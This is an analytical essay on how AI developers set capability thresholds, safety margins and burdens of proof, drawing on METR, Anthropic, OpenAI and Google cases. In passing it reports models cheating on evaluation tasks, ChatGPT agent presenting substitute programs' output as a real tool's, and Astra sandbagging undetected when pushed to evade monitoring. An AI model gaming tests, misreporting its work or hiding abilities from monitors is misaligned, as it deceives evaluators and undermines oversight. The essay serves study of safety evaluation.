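The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from a decision about marking. If time horizons double every four months, that difference equals about 18 months of progress.

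Each way of scoring a cheating attempt has a drawback. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting cheating as success credits the model with software work it never did, though a model that finds a flaw in its own test has shown a skill that matters for cyberattacks. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

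METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of its rivals. It therefore did not believe that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This judgement seems reasonable, but the time horizon alone could not have supported it.

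The test also had few tasks at the lengths that mattered. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take people 16 hours or more. In January, METR (2026) said it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the times for the rest. It added longer tasks in November, when it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

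### How large the elicitation gap is

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with the best available methods. Early estimates of the gap are now mainly of historical interest because they concern much weaker models. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompting, tools and light additional training. For most of these techniques, a developer would have needed more than five times as much training compute to get the same improvement, and for some, more than twenty times as much.

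In 2024, METR compared versions of GPT-4 and found that OpenAI's additional training had raised the model's success on METR's tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own attempts to improve the model's tools and prompts added only eight points, which could be due to chance. Testers who work on a model for a few weeks may therefore find much less of its hidden ability than its developer eventually will.

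The more recent ARC-AGI-3 results show how hard it is to turn such evidence into one number. With the specialised harness, Astra scored 1.6 times as high as with the neutral one, and its failures fell from 37.3% to 0.1%, a factor of 373. A developer cannot infer from either figure how much a better harness would lengthen the model's time horizon or increase the help it could give someone attacking a network. To find out, testers would have to run the actual dangerous tasks with both weak and strong tools and compare the results on the threshold's scale.

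### Calculating a margin

A developer that knows how fast models improve and how often it tests them can work out how far below the limit to put its alert. The following example is invented. A developer decides that models with a time horizon of 40 hours need stronger safeguards. Time horizons double every four months, and the developer tests every six. Between two tests, ability can grow by a factor of

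2<sup>6/4</sup> ≈ 2.8

A model that tests at just under 14 hours could therefore reach 40 hours by the next test:

40 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 14

The alert belongs at about 14 hours. Suppose the developer also thinks that better elicitation could lengthen the time horizon by another 1.5 times. A measured horizon of 9.4 hours might then be a true horizon of 14, so the alert has to come down:

40 ÷ (2.8 × 1.5) ≈ 9.4

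The doubling time makes a large difference, because it is in the exponent.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Alert | Alert with a 1.5-fold elicitation gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 22 hours | 15 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 14 hours | 9.4 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 13 hours | 8.4 hours |
| 2 months | 8 times | 5 hours | 3.3 hours |

METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI models could finish doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. It also reports that the best models could by then finish tasks of about a working week. A real limit of 40 hours would therefore already have come too late.

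GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon of 11.3 hours under METR's standard scoring is below this example's 14-hour alert but above its 9.4-hour one, so the allowance for elicitation determines whether anyone looks further. Under the other two treatments of cheating, the model is already past the 40-hour limit. A developer therefore has to decide how to count cheating before calculating a margin.

The calculation so far only ensures that a model can't go from below the alert to above the limit without a test in between. It leaves no time to respond. In the worst case, a model passes one test just below the alert, and the next test finds its successor at 40 hours with no new safeguards ready. If safeguards take three months to build, the margin has to cover nine months of growth instead of six:

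40 ÷ (2<sup>9/4</sup> × 1.5) ≈ 5.6 hours

The developer should also allow for sampling error by comparing the upper end of its confidence interval with the alert. In its earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is more than twice the estimate, a difference equal to over four months of growth if horizons double every four months.

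METR handled the margin differently in that case. It had already judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated research or from models copying themselves beyond human control, so it only had to check that the new model was such an increment, with no important change in its design, training incentives or access. This kind of margin doesn't need a doubling time, but it depends on recognising when a change is no longer incremental.

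### When growth is not steady

A margin based on past growth fails if growth speeds up. Infobae reports that METR estimated the acceleration in Anthropic's models at close to twofold, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the developer in the example had assumed a four-month doubling time, its alert before any allowance for elicitation should have been at 10 hours for an acceleration of 1.3, or 1.8 hours for an acceleration of 3, instead of at 14. These numbers are only illustrative, because METR measured the acceleration on a benchmark index and not on time horizons, but they show that uncertainty about acceleration alone can move the alert almost sixfold.

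Equal multiples of task length may also differ in how much harder they make a task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length above that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

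This would have mattered a great deal to a developer with a limit of 30 minutes and an alert at 10. A model needs very little extra ability to get from 10 minutes to 30, even though the alert is at a third of the limit. The gap between 14 and 40 hours gives better protection if the pattern Fithian found for longer tasks continues that far. A developer can check this by plotting success against task length near its alert, and the margin should be wider where the curve is flat.

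### Alert thresholds at Google

Google DeepMind's framework defines alert thresholds for its main capability thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels. An alert is meant to flag that a model may reach one of these levels before the next full assessment. Alerts may be based on expert judgement and other information as well as test results, so an alert threshold need not be a cut-off score.

Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable, so the interval between assessments varies. In its first framework, in 2024, Google aimed to test its models every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of additional training.

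The company also tries to test the systems that people are likely to build with a model, by adding tools and computing time. It is less cautious than usual about automated AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into that than Google does, and because it can also use evidence about its own progress. By that reasoning, research automation needs a smaller allowance for elicitation than biological weapons do.

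In early 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for Google's Critical Capability Level on help with high-impact cyberattacks. The level was then defined as cutting the cost of such attacks by a factor of ten or more. Google judged that the model had not reached the level itself, but thought a revised version might in the next few months. Newman and colleagues quote its response: "we have accelerated our mitigation efforts and are putting in place our response plan." In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It released that model with additional safeguards as a precaution while it studied the result.

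The cyber alert let Google start work on safeguards without having to prove that its model was dangerous. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it again reported that the model had passed the alert but not the Critical Capability Level, so the first warning had come at least one generation of models early.

After an alert, Google staff first assess how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level, with outside experts if needed, and then draw up a response plan. The alert doesn't oblige Google to add safeguards. If staff judge the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Google can also test more often or adjust its alerts if progress is fast enough to make the margin inadequate.

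The clause makes sense when a test turns out to be much easier than the dangerous task, because the alert threshold is then too low, and leaving it there would only teach staff to ignore the alert. But it also lets a company raise a threshold just after one of its models has reached it, when the company has most to gain from doing so. Google's framework does not specify how distant a model must be, or how wide the margin should remain. Outsiders could judge such a change much better if the company published the growth rate, testing interval and elicitation gap used to set both the old threshold and the new one.

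### When to test again

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, tied its margin to its testing schedule. The company would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and it aimed to design its tests with a sixfold buffer, so that they would give a warning while the dangerous ability was still that far away. The buffer was larger than the interval by a factor of

6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

This left some room for weak elicitation, but not much. If testers had missed a single technique worth a fivefold increase in compute, which was typical in the review by Davidson and colleagues, then by the next test a model could have advanced by the equivalent of 4 × 5 = 20 times the compute measured at the last one. Anthropic separately required new tests after three months of such improvements, which it changed to six months in October 2024. It also had its testers forecast informally whether further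 training and better elicitation would change the results before the next round.

Anthropic's rewritten policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the fourfold rule. The company now publishes reports on the risks from its models every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it explains how that model changes the analysis.

If tests are scheduled by growth in effective compute, they automatically become more frequent when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If the pace doubled, it would take less than four months. With a fixed interval of six months, the same acceleration would raise growth between tests from 3 times to 9 times, unless somebody noticed and shortened the interval. Anthropic has admitted that it did not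 always notice such an acceleration promptly.

Effective compute is hard to estimate, and a company can get it wrong when most of its progress comes from new kinds of training. A time limit catches improvements that the compute estimate misses. The 2024 rule used whichever trigger came first, which was better than using either one alone.

### The objection that margins are guesses

Critics of safety margins can point out that nearly every input is uncertain. In the example, the alert could reasonably be set at 22 hours or 8.4 hours, depending on the doubling time and the allowance for elicitation. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to include a margin, but that doesn't make the size of the margin easier to justify.

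Some also think the tests already exaggerate what models can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is growing. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. If he is right, a developer that lowers its alert threshold to allow for ability the tests missed is correcting in the wrong direction.

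This point is strong for automated research but weaker for cyberattacks, where an attacker often has a clear-cut goal too. A stolen password either works or doesn't, and the attacker can let a model keep trying until it finds one that works. A developer should therefore choose a separate margin for each danger rather than assume that every test errs by the same amount.

Recent forecasts of AI's cyber abilities have been too low. AISI repeatedly raised its own during 2026, and models still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. Five months after the first model finished The Last Ones, OpenAI released one that could solve the much harder Zero Energy. This is only one institute's record in one field, but its staff study these models full time and had strong reason to get the forecasts right.

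The cost of too wide a margin is also easy to overstate. Suppose that the developer in the example allows for a 1.5-fold elicitation gap and there turns out to be none. With a four-month doubling time, the alert comes

4 × log<sub>2</sub> 1.5 ≈ 2.3 months

earlier than it needed to. The developer starts building its safeguards 2.3 months too soon. If it had assumed no gap and there was one, it would have started 2.3 months too late, with a dangerous model possibly in use for that time. Few companies would find these equally bad, provided that the alert leads to closer testing and preparation and doesn't stop a release by itself.

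If the margin is too wide, every new model sets off the alert and staff learn nothing from it. With a two-month doubling time, the alert in the example falls to 3.3 hours, which ordinary models passed long ago. Raising the alert without changing the test schedule would give up the protection the developer wanted, so it would do better to test more often. With a four-month doubling time, testing every three months instead of every six raises the alert from 9.4 hours to about 16, because less can change between tests. The developer then has fewer false alarms without taking more risk, but must pay for two more rounds of testing a year.

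## Who must prove what when results are inconclusive

A wide safety margin makes a developer look closely at a model early, but the closer look may be inconclusive too. Whether safeguards then apply depends on who has the burden of proof. A rule can require them only once someone has shown that the model is over the threshold, or it can require them unless someone has shown that it is under. Criminal courts take the first approach and acquit a defendant whose guilt is in doubt. Medicines regulators take the second and keep a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe.

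The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but differ when it is inconclusive. For example, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at The Last Ones, which could not show whether its true success rate was above or below a 20% limit. The second rule would require extra safeguards for the model, and the first would not.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 used the second rule, requiring the company to strengthen its protections if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. The table of thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists safeguards for models that cross a threshold, which sounds like the first rule, but OpenAI has often applied the second in practice. It even does so for single answers, counting a refusal as a success when it judges whether a model has crossed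 a biology threshold, so that refusals don't hide what the model knows (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026).

### The cost of each mistake

A developer can choose between the rules by comparing the costs of being wrong, just as it can when it places a cut-off score. If C is the cost of needless safeguards, M the cost of missing a model that has crossed the threshold, and p the probability that it has, safeguards are the better choice when

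p × M > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C ÷ (C + M)

This gives the familiar 5% when M is twenty times C, and 50% when the two costs are equal.

The formula also shows how much worse one error must be than the other to justify each burden of proof. Suppose a developer adds safeguards only when it is 95% sure that a model is over the threshold. That makes sense only if needless safeguards are 19 times as bad as a missed crossing. If it instead keeps safeguards on until it is 95% sure that the model is under the threshold, a missed crossing must be 19 times as bad as needless safeguards. The first ratio would be hard to defend for biological weapons. For a milder harm, such as a model that writes convincing spam, the two errors might be about equally bad, and then neither rule would be right.

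### What the formula leaves out

People disagree about the costs, and M is especially hard to estimate because it is itself a probability multiplied by a harm. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose that the harm would be $200 billion, and that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards has a 1% chance of causing it. M is then $2 billion. If needless safeguards cost $100 million, the ratio is 20 and the developer should act at 5%. Someone who put the chance at 0.1% would act only at 33%, and someone who put it at 10% would act at 0.5%. (Apart from the definition of severe harm, these figures are invented.)

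A company pays for its own safeguards but would bear only part of the damage from an attack, through lawsuits and lost customers. If M is twenty times C and the company would bear a tenth of M, acting becomes worthwhile for the company at a probability of 33% instead of 5%. Between 5% and 33%, the company would gain by leaving out safeguards that the public needs.

Safeguards also burden users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra may mistakenly interrupt legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. If a safeguard stops a hospital's security team from finding a flaw before criminals do, C includes the resulting harm.

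Finally, the formula covers only two choices, but a developer can often test further. Suppose that p is 10% and M is twenty times C. Safeguards then have an expected cost of 0.9C, and releasing the model without them has an expected cost of 2C. If a further test would settle the question for 0.2C, the developer should run it first. But this works only if the model stays unreleased or protected during the test, because otherwise the developer would be running the risk it was trying to measure.

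### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made its choice about Claude Opus 4 partly in advance. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged that model far enough below its weapons threshold to need only ordinary protections, but expected later models to be near or over the threshold. It therefore decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before they were required, and wanted time to improve them.

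By the time Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, the evidence had become more worrying. The model was clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and the uplift it gave participants in the human trial was close to Anthropic's cut-off. Some outside testers said its behavior was different in kind from that of any model they had examined. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for the stronger protections, and that determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold.

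Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around them, and used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's parameters from theft. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a file as large as a model would be slow to steal.

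The second rule did not apply to Claude Sonnet 4 because its improvements were too modest to bring it near the threshold. Anthropic also ruled out the need for the next higher level of protection for Opus 4.

Anthropic called the decision precautionary. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that had reached the level differed from one that the company treated as if it had. Anthropic's rule required the same safeguards for both, because they applied unless the company could show that the model was well below the threshold. The difference was that Anthropic could later withdraw the precautionary safeguards. It promised to keep evaluating Opus 4 and said it might remove or adjust them if the model turned out to be under the threshold. It does not appear to have published a conclusion.

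### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The results in biology were mixed. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. The agent also partly succeeded at a task that would help someone obtain a pathogen by evading controls. But it did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting and scored below the median human expert on a test of laboratory procedures. When it couldn't run a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's.

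Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set back a moderately experienced person by months.

OpenAI rated the agent High, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI explained that its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and that small improvements could together push a model past it. Comparing each model only with the one before would miss this combined effect, just as a limit on the risk each release adds can miss growth in the total risk.

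Because of the High rating, OpenAI added a two-stage monitor that checked all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picked out anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then decided whether the user could safely see it. OpenAI tuned both to catch more dangerous material, accepting more false alarms. On a set of difficult examples, the second stage caught 84% of the dangerous ones, but 35% of the examples it flagged were harmless. Those figures would differ in ordinary use, where hard cases are rarer.

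Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and held the decision up as an example for other developers. But the post *ChatGPT Agent* criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had put in place the security controls that a High rating requires, and added that outsiders could hardly have disproved a claim that it had. If nobody can check the safeguards, a precautionary rating offers less protection than it seems to.

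Later evidence has not settled whether the agent was over the threshold. Active Site's laboratory trial with novices that summer included OpenAI's models, but it was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate. In August OpenAI rated GPT-5 High, again without definitive evidence and in almost the same words. It gave its later models the same rating.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI used a more systematic method to assess cyberattack capability. It studied past incidents that did severe harm and found that they all required three skills: discovering serious flaws, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently enough to operate at scale or avoid detection. It chose a test for each skill and gave each test a cut-off, which it called a canary threshold. If a model failed any of the tests, OpenAI could normally conclude that it was below High. Passing all three was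 "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, so that result left the question open.

In November 2025 OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but expected rapid improvement to continue. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first to pass all three tests. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once in 16 tries, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

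Consistency improved much less. OpenAI had found GPT-5.2-Codex not consistent enough for High. It tested consistency with CVE-Bench, which measures how reliably a model breaks into vulnerable websites. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and the newer model scored 90%. With three attempts at each of 34 tasks, the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance.

Other evidence suggested that the model was still below High. It could not complete a scenario that required it to evade a network's defences, and Irregular found that it solved none of the multi-stage attacks in another test, CyScenarioBench. OpenAI nevertheless treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, left out this uncertainty when he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

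OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations for dangerous activity and tracked repeated violations by each account. Logged-in users still had the advanced abilities by default, but anyone who used the riskier ones often had to verify their identity. This kept the burden on ordinary programmers low, which makes precaution easier to justify.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have settled this case either. In September, it still described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it had "treated as" High. By then it had retired CVE-Bench and one of the other two tests because newer models had saturated them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, could solve six of the ten CyScenarioBench challenges at least once. If GPT-5.3-Codex was below High, OpenAI may therefore have introduced its safeguards only a few months before it needed them.

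### Astra

Of the four decisions, only the Astra decision went from doubt to a firm rating of the same model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before from expert assessments and several days of test results. A model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

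On the same day, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements and began to monitor all tasks in which the model acted on its own. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In response to the provisional finding, OpenAI restricted work on Astra but did not stop all of it.

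These precautions used substantial computing and delayed research and training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing needed for monitoring at about 20% of the computing being monitored. On 18 August, many of the company's research tasks and its largest planned training run were still on hold. It had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI was responding both to the provisional rating and to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

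The company used the time to run more tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes three pieces of evidence behind the final rating:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks.
- OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra gained full control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.
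- Specialists gave Astra a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

The worry about ExploitBench was justified. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task where Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from 2024. The 100% score therefore could not show what the model would do with an unfamiliar flaw.

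The specialists' assessment was the closest to the definition of Critical. They supervised the model for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra first broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the specialists then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release. They told Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

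Irregular's results were less conclusive. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its successes used previously unknown flaws in browsers and phones. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The methods also differed, since OpenAI gave its model web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet.

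The definition of Critical refers to "many" well-protected systems, and OpenAI described two successes of its own, so the final rating still involved judgement. That judgement seems reasonable because the two successes were on widely used products and Astra needed no expert guidance. Astra's later results on AISI's Zero Energy range also fit the rating, though that range had weaker defences than a real network.

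OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and added a monitor that can stop unauthorised actions. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass the model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI admitted that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it intended in the long run.

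### The argument for precaution

Those who would make developers prove that a model is under the threshold rely on four premises:

1. A missed crossing does much more harm than needless safeguards.
2. Near a threshold, tests often can't settle a model's status before the developer has to decide.
3. The developer controls the model and most of the tests, so it can resolve the doubt more easily than anyone else.
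4. A developer can remove needless safeguards, but nobody can undo a catastrophe.

The premise about harm is strong for biological weapons but weaker for cyberattacks, because safeguards also hold back defenders. If attackers can use another company's model while defenders lose access to Astra, needless safeguards could make networks less safe. The usual reply is to give vetted defenders more access, as OpenAI plans to do. This reduces the harm to defenders but doesn't eliminate it, since a small organisation may need the model's help and have no way to qualify.

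#### Whether anything can be ruled out

The premise about inconclusive tests leads to the objection that, as models saturate the tests, developers can no longer show that any new model is under the threshold. Every model then gets the higher rating, so the rating no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI's practice in biology since ChatGPT agent looks much like this. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, Astra scored 48%, well above the cut-off of 36.4%, and OpenAI is considering retiring the test.

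Developers have still cleared some models. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4, and OpenAI ruled out a High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex in AI research, though it rated the model High for cyberattacks. Developers can also write harder tests. To test for Critical ability in biology, OpenAI had Astra predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. Astra scored 0.40 on a test of how changes to a protein affect its function, against a cut-off of 0.60, and missed the cut-offs on the other new tests too. These results are reassuring, but OpenAI calls the cut-offs preliminary. It based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and expects to change its methods as it learns more.

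A low score is also weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model can hide it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test, or sandbag, without being caught. This doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted. OpenAI's framework suggests that, if sandbagging becomes a problem, the company should find a way to draw out the hidden ability or assume a cautious upper limit on it.

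Another answer to the objection is that precaution doesn't require certainty. No finite number of tests can reduce the probability that a model has crossed a threshold to zero, so a developer that took "cannot rule out" literally would never clear a model. Under the cost formula, the developer can clear a model once that probability is low enough, such as 5%. But the companies' announcements about these four models gave no probabilities, so "cannot rule out" could mean 6% or 60%, and outsiders can't tell how cautious the companies were.

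#### Whether it penalises careful testers

Requiring the developer to resolve the doubt gives it a reason to run more tests, because more tests help it get its upper bound under the limit. A developer that ran none would need the safeguards. Some may object that this requirement punishes thorough testing, since the harder a company looks for danger, the more it finds, but this is wrong about the number of tests. The opposite burden of proof rewards ignorance, because a company that never tests its model will never find that it is over the limit.

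The complaint is fairer when it concerns elicitation. A developer that built better tools and found that its model succeeded more often than the limit allowed would have to add safeguards, while a rival with the same model and poor tools could stay under the limit and avoid them. Regulators or outside reviewers could refuse to accept a low score without evidence of a serious effort to elicit a higher one. Irregular, for example, allowed GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000 turns on each challenge and restarted it when it gave up or asked for hints. A careful company can still lose business to one that follows no safety framework, and changing who bears the burden of proof within a voluntary framework cannot prevent that.

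#### Whether a provisional rating is ever settled

A company can in principle remove safeguards later, but there is little sign of this in these four cases. OpenAI confirmed its suspicion about Astra within a month, while the status of the other three models appears unresolved. A company has little reason to spend months resolving the status of a model it is about to replace, and the next model will probably be closer to the threshold or over it. By the time the company had an answer, it might need the same safeguards for its newer models anyway.

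This is a fair reason to keep the safeguards in place, but not to leave the question open. A developer that acts at 5% should expect many needless ratings. When M is twenty times C, precaution at that level breaks even at 20 false alarms for every real crossing. One confirmed case out of four is therefore not evidence of excessive caution, and we can't tell from the three unsettled cases whether the companies acted at 5% or at 50%. Settling such cases would also provide data, now scarce, on how often models with a given score really have the dangerous ability.

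Inconclusive results would be easier to handle if a developer announcing a provisional rating also stated which result would confirm it, which would remove it, and when it will decide. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could have said that a success on CyScenarioBench would confirm the rating, and given Irregular three more months and better tools to look for one. The testing could continue after a newer model replaced GPT-5.3-Codex, because the older model's abilities would still show whether the canary thresholds were set correctly.

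## How thresholds are revised

A threshold set on early evidence will often turn out to be wrong, and the developer should then change it. In the invented example of laboratory troubleshooting questions, the cut-off was 80%. If a trial later finds that novices do no better with models that score 85% than with no model, the developer should raise the cut-off. But a developer whose newest model has just scored 82% also has a motive to raise it, and would probably cite the same trial. The new number would be the same either way, so outsiders have to judge a revision by how the developer arrived at it.

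### Telling a correction from an excuse

The best sign of an honest revision is that the developer said in advance what evidence would justify it. For example, a developer might commit to raising the cut-off to 85% if a trial of at least 300 novices finds no benefit. If the trial finds none a year later, critics would have little reason to accuse the developer of searching for an excuse. Without such a commitment, a developer can collect ten pieces of evidence and cite only the two that favour a higher limit.

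The timing of a revision can also suggest why it was made. Raising the cut-off while every model scores below 50% gains the developer little, but raising it a week after a model scores 82% can allow a release that the old cut-off would have blocked. A late change deserves more scrutiny, but it may still be right, because people study a threshold most closely when a model is near it and are most likely to find its faults then.

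Outsiders can also count how often a developer tightens its limits and how often it loosens them. If early thresholds are as likely to be too strict as too lax, about half of all revisions should tighten them, and eight or more out of ten would loosen them by chance only about 5.5% of the time. A developer that deliberately started out too strict would have good reason to loosen more often, but it should have said so at the time.

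Managers and shareholders both gain from an earlier release, so their approval of a threshold change means less than approval from someone who gains nothing from it. Approval also means more when the approver has seen the test results and could have refused.

### Ten revisions

The table lists ten of the larger changes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have made since 2024. A change counts as looser if it lets the developer do less about an equally capable model.

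| Date | Change | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Anthropic responds to models that could copy themselves and survive unaided with more testing, no longer automatically with stronger safeguards | Looser |
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI research | Tighter |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Tighter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion from its framework | Looser |
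| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a clause on competitors | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Looser |
| April 2026 | Google adds two lower capability levels | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its threshold for AI research | Looser |

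Six of the ten changes loosened a threshold. If each change were equally likely to loosen or tighten one, six or more of the ten would loosen one about 38% of the time, so the count is no evidence of bias. Someone else might pick a different ten, and the changes vary greatly in importance.

The May 2025 change shows how the tests can conflict. In what it called a minor revision, Anthropic relaxed a requirement eight days before it had to meet that requirement for the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model to get ASL-3 protections. However, Anthropic gave specific reasons that others can dispute. It argued that a weapons catastrophe would need many people with access to an unguarded model, that a general method of bypassing the safeguards was more likely than theft to give them that access, and that few employees could steal a model. Google, by contrast, added protections against insiders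 in April 2026.

### The threshold for AI research

Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for AI research. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out the lower level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced both levels, including the lower one that Anthropic was about to reach, with a single, more demanding threshold.

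The new policy kept much of the duty attached to the lower level. A model that crossed that level would have obliged Anthropic to identify the risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. The new policy calls for a similar argument about any AI system that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results, and Anthropic was already publishing reports on that risk.

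Version 3.0 set the new threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress. The distinction mattered because employees later told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive, well over double. On its website, Anthropic described the April edits as leaving the substance largely unchanged, but the policy's changelog lists "some substantive changes" in how the company defines this threshold.

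By July the comparison was with the fastest progress that Anthropic had seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. This probably raised the bar. If an index of AI ability had risen by 8 points a year on average and by 12 in its best stretch, doubling the average would take 16 points a year and doubling the best stretch would take 24. (These figures are invented.)

The July revision also settled how the threshold applies if AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose progress had been running at 10 points a year and a chip shortage would have cut it to 4, but AI kept it at 10. Progress would be 2.5 times as fast as it would have been without AI, but under the July text the threshold isn't met, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the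 start of runaway self-improvement.

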